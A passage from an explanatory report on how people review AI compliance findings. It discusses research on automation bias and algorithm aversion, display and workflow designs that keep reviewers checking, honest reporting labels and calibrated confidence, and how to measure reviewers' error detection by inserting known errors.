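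Making reviewers aware of automation bias may also do little by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the research available in 2010 that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Later methods may work better, but a warning alone is one of the weakest forms of instruction.

The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. That is often disputed, as with "as long as we need it" in Fernhill's notice. If a reviewer accepts the tool's strict reading of that phrase, an authority cannot tell from the decision alone whether the reviewer agreed with it or deferred to the tool.

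Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being prepared for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it. Under the present rules, a design that encourages over-reliance does not make a system high-risk.

### Reviewers who distrust the tool

People sometimes distrust automated output rather than defer to it, and in some settings distrust is more common. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The same reaction may explain why some reviewers in the Portuguese funding programme lost confidence in their tool after minor errors. It can lead reviewers to reject correct findings because of an earlier,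 unrelated mistake.

Surveys from 2026 found considerable distrust of AI output. In CUBE's survey of more than 2,000 senior practitioners, 57% did not yet trust AI output for critical decisions. In the Datarails survey, finance teams spent 26% of their working week checking AI output, and only 5% of the financial officers would give the board an AI-written financial report that no person had reviewed. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Both companies also sell products they market as making AI output easier to trust.

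Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) describes a survey of 5,000 employees who use AI or automation at work. Many of them redo work by hand when they can't tell how a system reached its answer, and override output when they think the process behind it was set up wrongly. Some use AI only because their employer requires it. A company's records could therefore show that staff use a review tool often, even if they repeat the whole review by hand, which avoids over-reliance but saves no time.

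People may also accept advice selectively. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, comparing how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. In none of them did people defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. Laux and Ruschemeier cite this research as an example of automation bias in public administration, but its results are evidence against that bias.

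In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers had tested them shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. In compliance review, someone who already distrusts a supplier might similarly accept every flag on its contract but question the same flags on a trusted partner's.

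These experiments also suggest that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. If so, a reviewer might accept a wrong finding just as readily from a senior colleague, and removing the "AI" label would change little.

Experienced staff can recognise and reject wrong output, at least when they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a US child-welfare hotline where workers used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case.

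## Arranging the display and the workflow so that reviewers keep checking

Whether reviewers notice a wrong finding, as the child-welfare workers noticed wrong scores, depends partly on what the tool shows them and when. Applied to requirement 7 of Fernhill's notice, the main designs look like this:

| Design | What the reviewer sees | What it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden decision | The retention sentences, highlighted, with no finding | Copying the tool's answer | More time per finding |
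| Judgement first | The notice and the requirement, then the finding after the reviewer has answered | Starting from the tool's answer | The reviewer does every check in full |
| Evidence for and against | The case for "satisfied" and the case for "not satisfied" | Persuasion by a one-sided argument | More to read, some of it weak |
| Layers | "1 of 12 needs attention", which opens into findings and then quotations | Skimming a long list | Evidence that nobody opens |
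| Detail by risk | Full evidence for requirement 7, one line for the contact address | Time spent on trivial items | Little scrutiny of confident errors |

A tool can combine several of these arrangements. Most of the evidence on them comes from tasks other than compliance review, such as medical decisions, word puzzles and academic writing.

### Showing passages without the decision

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, do something close to compliance review. They check each article against a list of criteria and record why they exclude it. Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026), in *TiAb Review Plugin*, describe a free browser extension for this work. A language model processes the full article and returns a decision, a probability, and two to five quotations with page numbers. A project setting then controls how much of this the reviewers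 see:

| Level | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| None | The article, with nothing from the model |
| Neutral (the default) | The model's passages, all highlighted in one colour, without its decision or probability |
| Full | The decision, the probability, and passages marked as favouring inclusion or exclusion |

The neutral level helps with the search but leaves the judgement to the reviewer. In Fernhill's notice, it would direct the reviewer to section 6 without suggesting that anything is wrong there. The choice of passages can still mislead, for instance if the tool highlights only the sentence about order records.

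Once the reviewers have finished, the project can reveal everything. The extension then flags conflicting decisions and, separately, articles that everyone excluded but for different reasons. In compliance review, the second kind of flag could expose a correct verdict that rests on a wrong finding. Kataoka and colleagues have not yet tested how the three levels affect reviewers.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested a related design with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who explored without a recommendation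 took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

The recommendations did change how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Signal-detection theory measures this with the criterion c:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of present themes that a person reports, F is the share of absent themes that the person reports, and z converts each share into a score on the normal curve. A higher criterion, c, means more reluctance to say yes. Compared with working alone, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. A compliance reviewer whose criterion fell this way would accept "satisfied" on weaker evidence.

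Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it was not clearly harmful in their experiment. People working alone were too reluctant to report a theme (baseline c was 1.16, where zero is neutral), and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. The difference between a bare recommendation and no recommendation (0.10) is also small enough to be chance. Adding an explanation had a clearer effect, which agrees with the CSIRO result on written explanations.

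Hiding the AI's recommendation can also deprive people of useful help. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians had to decide under time pressure whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. They had either no AI support, an AI summary of the patient's information, or the summary followed by a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. With the summary alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no support, but this difference was not statistically significant.

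The recommendation may have helped less than this suggests, because results with the summary alone and with the summary plus a recommendation did not differ significantly. The two displays were also identical until the recommendation appeared at the end, yet final answers chosen before that point were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with the summary alone. Some clinicians later corrected wrong early answers, which explains part of this gap, but chance may explain some of it too.

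### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

Most of those clinicians had already made up their minds when the recommendation arrived, so it worked as a second opinion. A compliance tool could create the same order by withholding its finding until the reviewer has chosen "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think before accepting an answer.

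Much of this research builds on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. People with no AI still did much better on those meals, identifying the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under the forcing designs and 8% with an immediate suggestion. Over all the meals, forcing made people no more accurate than showing the suggestion at once.

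Later results are mixed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people gave their own opinion before they saw the AI's, and those who took longer to form it were less likely to change it. That would protect a reviewer from wrong findings but could also lead them to reject right ones. People without experience of AI easily gave up correct answers, even after committing to them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which none of the three forcing methods reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

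The type of question also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for several writing tasks. Before giving feedback, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions produced significantly less over-reliance than the what-if question, but none of the three versions differed significantly from having no question, although the abstract reports that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that question was associated with less accurate feedback. A compliance department therefore can't assume that a prompt will help just because it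 sounds thoughtful.

When reviewers judge first, the tool can also catch what they missed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes how two people independently overlooked a relevant study that two language models both identified. The reviewers changed their decision after reading the models' reasons. If they had seen the models' answers first, nobody could have told whether they had judged the study for themselves.

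The same order can apply to decisions about the rules. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research workflow in which people settle questions of method before they can see any results. A compliance team could likewise decide whether "as long as we need it" counts as a criterion before learning how many of its notices would fail. The study did not measure how people behaved at the workflow's decision points.

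Asking first takes more of the reviewer's time, since they have to do the whole check before receiving any help. In the Default Assistant trial, the largest gains came from requirements that took a lot of searching, and this design would lose those gains. Adding neutral highlights would keep some of them.

### Requiring a written reason

A less drastic option is to show the finding at once but require a sentence of justification for each decision. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and another also had to give a reason each time:

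| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Median time for the other students | 120.5 seconds | 296.6 seconds |

The fall in acceptance of flawed suggestions was statistically significant, unlike the small rise for sound ones. The reasons therefore made students more selective rather than more negative overall. This is among the most encouraging results on keeping people attentive, though the participants were students editing their own work.

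A third group could accept the whole list with one choice, and 32.3% did so. Almost the same share accepted everything when students had to decide on each item. Splitting the decision into eight parts apparently did little by itself to stop students from accepting the whole list. A compliance tool with an "accept" button for each of its 36 findings may get much the same result as one with a single button for the whole file.

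Giving reasons took about 22 extra seconds per suggestion, which would add about 13 minutes to a loan file with 36 findings. Many of the reasons were shallow. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. If busy reviewers learn to paste a stock phrase, the benefit could disappear.

In this experiment, reviewers had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a finding, so accepting was no easier than rejecting. If giving reasons for everything would take too long, a tool could require them for both decisions on only the most important requirements. This would add about six minutes per file for the 16 rules that the Austrian bank's expert marked as critical.

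### Evidence for and against

A tool can also show the evidence on each side instead of a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach evaluative AI and gives an example from dermatology. The system rules out unlikely conditions, presents several plausible ones, and lists the evidence for and against each. A variant in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) waits for the user's preferred answer and then shows only the evidence against it. If Fernhill's reviewer chose "satisfied", the tool would point to the phrase "as long as we need it".

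The small exam experiment described earlier gave this format some support. Benk and Miller's experiment suggests that designers should remove the recommendation when they add the second side, because people who had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives lowered their criterion by 0.21, about as much as people who had only a recommendation.

This format suits requirements that depend on interpretation. It makes less sense for plain facts, because a language model can argue against almost anything. A reviewer who reads a paragraph doubting whether Fernhill's street address counts as contact details loses time and may take the next objection less seriously.

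### Layers, and more detail where it matters

A layered display starts with a short verdict that expands into findings, and each finding expands into its quotations. This keeps a long list manageable, but people often stop at the first layer. In the fact-checking experiment, people opened less of the evidence when an explanation was on the screen. It would therefore be safer for each finding to show the quotation when opened and keep the written explanation collapsed.

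*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that links such layers for depositions, which are sworn testimony taken before a trial. Its nine transcripts average about 3,760 lines. A language model first extracts the key facts from a transcript, with page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as present, partially present or missing in an AI-written summary. Clicking a fact's citation takes the lawyer to the testimony.

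The prototype also rates each citation in the summary separately for accuracy, coverage of the statement, and sufficiency. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited testimony gives the amount without mentioning life insurance. The prototype rates the citation as accurate and covering the statement, but insufficient. In compliance review, a separate mark for sufficiency could warn the reviewer when a genuine quotation, such as Fernhill's sentence about order records, doesn't support the finding.

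The list of missing facts addresses omissions, which most displays handle badly. But a language model also writes this list, so any fact the model misses will not be on it. Farzi and colleagues report no test with lawyers, so it is unclear whether the marks would encourage lawyers to check more or to look only at the coloured parts.

The amount of detail can also vary with the stakes. The organisation decides in advance which requirements are severe, and the tool shows full evidence for those and for any low-confidence finding, with one line for everything else. Like the triage bands described earlier, this directs reviewers towards doubtful findings and away from errors reported with high confidence, so they should still open a few of the other findings at random.

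### How the model should report

A display can only show distinctions that the model's output contains. "Not satisfied" should mean that the tool found the relevant text and that it falls short. Other situations need labels of their own:

| Situation | Possible wording for a privacy notice |
|---|---|
| The text falls short | "Not satisfied: section 6 gives no period or criterion for browsing data." |
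| A full search found nothing | "Not found: no mention of a right to complain on any of the six pages." |
| The tool could not check | "Not checked: page 5 is an unreadable scan." |
| The answer depends on how one reads the rule | "Unclear: 'as long as we need it' may or may not count as a criterion." |

Depending on the case, the reviewer's next step is to read section 6, search for other wording, open page 5, or ask a lawyer. If the tool had retrieved only some of the pages, the second line would have to list which ones.

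The browser extension for systematic reviews records some of what it left out. It warns reviewers about PDFs without extractable text, marks articles it could not download, and logs how many the model judged, skipped or failed to process. A compliance report could open with a similar list of unread pages, missing attachments and requirements that nobody asked the tool to check, which for Fernhill would include Article 12.

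Uncertainty is most useful when the model ties it to a particular finding and explains the doubt, because a general warning doesn't show the reviewer what to check. All the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes, yet those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. The note may have helped a little, since the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

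Confidence scores help only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 50 findings a confidence of 90% and only 38 (76%) are correct, the tool should lower the figure or stop showing it. The wording should also be no firmer than the evidence. "The notice breaches Article 13" presents a disputed reading as settled, so the tool should instead say something the reviewer can check, such as "section 6 gives no period for browsing data".

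Developers' published guidelines for general-purpose models set similar aims. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls for calibrated confidence and for honesty about what the model did and didn't do. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, "not found" is better than a mistaken "satisfied", even a hedged one. These documents describe intended behaviour, so a company still has to test its own tool, especially if the tool's instructions tell the model to defend every finding.

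### Testing a tool with inserted errors

Speed and satisfaction are the easiest results to collect, but they can mislead. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports a pilot in which three expert reviewers used highlighted passages with a model's reasons. Average review time fell from 20 minutes per article to under one minute, and the reviewers rated almost all the explanations as clear. They agreed with the system 91% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether they would have noticed its mistakes.

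To find out, an organisation can insert known errors into the tool's output:

1. Choose documents on which experts have already agreed the correct findings.
2. Change some findings in ways that resemble the tool's real mistakes, such as a false flag, a missed defect, or a genuine quotation that doesn't support its finding.
3. Give each reviewer half the documents in one format and half in another, and swap the halves for other reviewers, so that nobody sees a document twice.
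4. Record how many inserted errors the reviewers catch, how many correct findings they reject, and how long each document takes.
5. Remove every inserted error before anyone acts on the results.

Someone should also check the deliberate errors. Tao and colleagues reviewed a sample of 152 of their AI-written suggestions, and 147 were sound or flawed as intended.

Suppose the reviewers catch 28 of 40 inserted errors, a detection rate of 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96:

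(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The organisation can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of errors, but not whether that share is closer to a fifth or nearly half. Smaller tests give wider intervals. *CARF* (2026) reports that a language model, screening articles without seeing the human decisions, identified 11 of 14 known human errors, which gives an interval of 52% to 92% by the same formula. The model also disagreed with the human decision on about 40% of all the articles, so a detection rate should be reported with a count of false alarms.

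The interval assumes that the errors are independent. If five reviewers each see eight errors and one of them accepts everything, that person alone accounts for eight misses, and the real uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

Now suppose the organisation compares two formats on 30 documents with twelve findings each. Of the 360 findings, 40 contain inserted errors and 320 are correct:

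| | Finding shown at once | Passages first, finding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors caught | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Correct findings rejected | 16 of 320 (5%) | 32 of 320 (10%) |
| Time per document | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

Reviewers seem to catch a larger share of errors with the second format, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points. The organisation would need about 120 errors per format to reliably detect a true difference of 15 points.

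Even if the difference is real, reviewers using the second format spent 90 extra minutes and made 16 extra false rejections to catch six more errors. Errors were unusually common in the test, at 11% of findings. If only 3% of findings are wrong in ordinary work, each additional error caught would take nearly an hour and come with about 11 extra false rejections.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. Inserting a few errors into the normal queue throughout the year would give a more realistic detection rate. Staff should know that this happens, but not when, and the results should be used to guide the tool's design, not to rank employees. The planted errors also give reviewers something to find during long stretches when the tool is right.

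The organisation should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. Kataoka and colleagues ran successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash model on the same 1,993 articles, with the same instruction to include an article when in doubt. Version 3.0 found 96.1% of the relevant articles. Version 3.8 found only 88.9%, although a larger share of the articles it selected were relevant. The comparison used one dataset and one prompt, but a compliance tool could change in the same way after a routine update, and its reviewers would still rely on what they had learned about the old version's mistakes.
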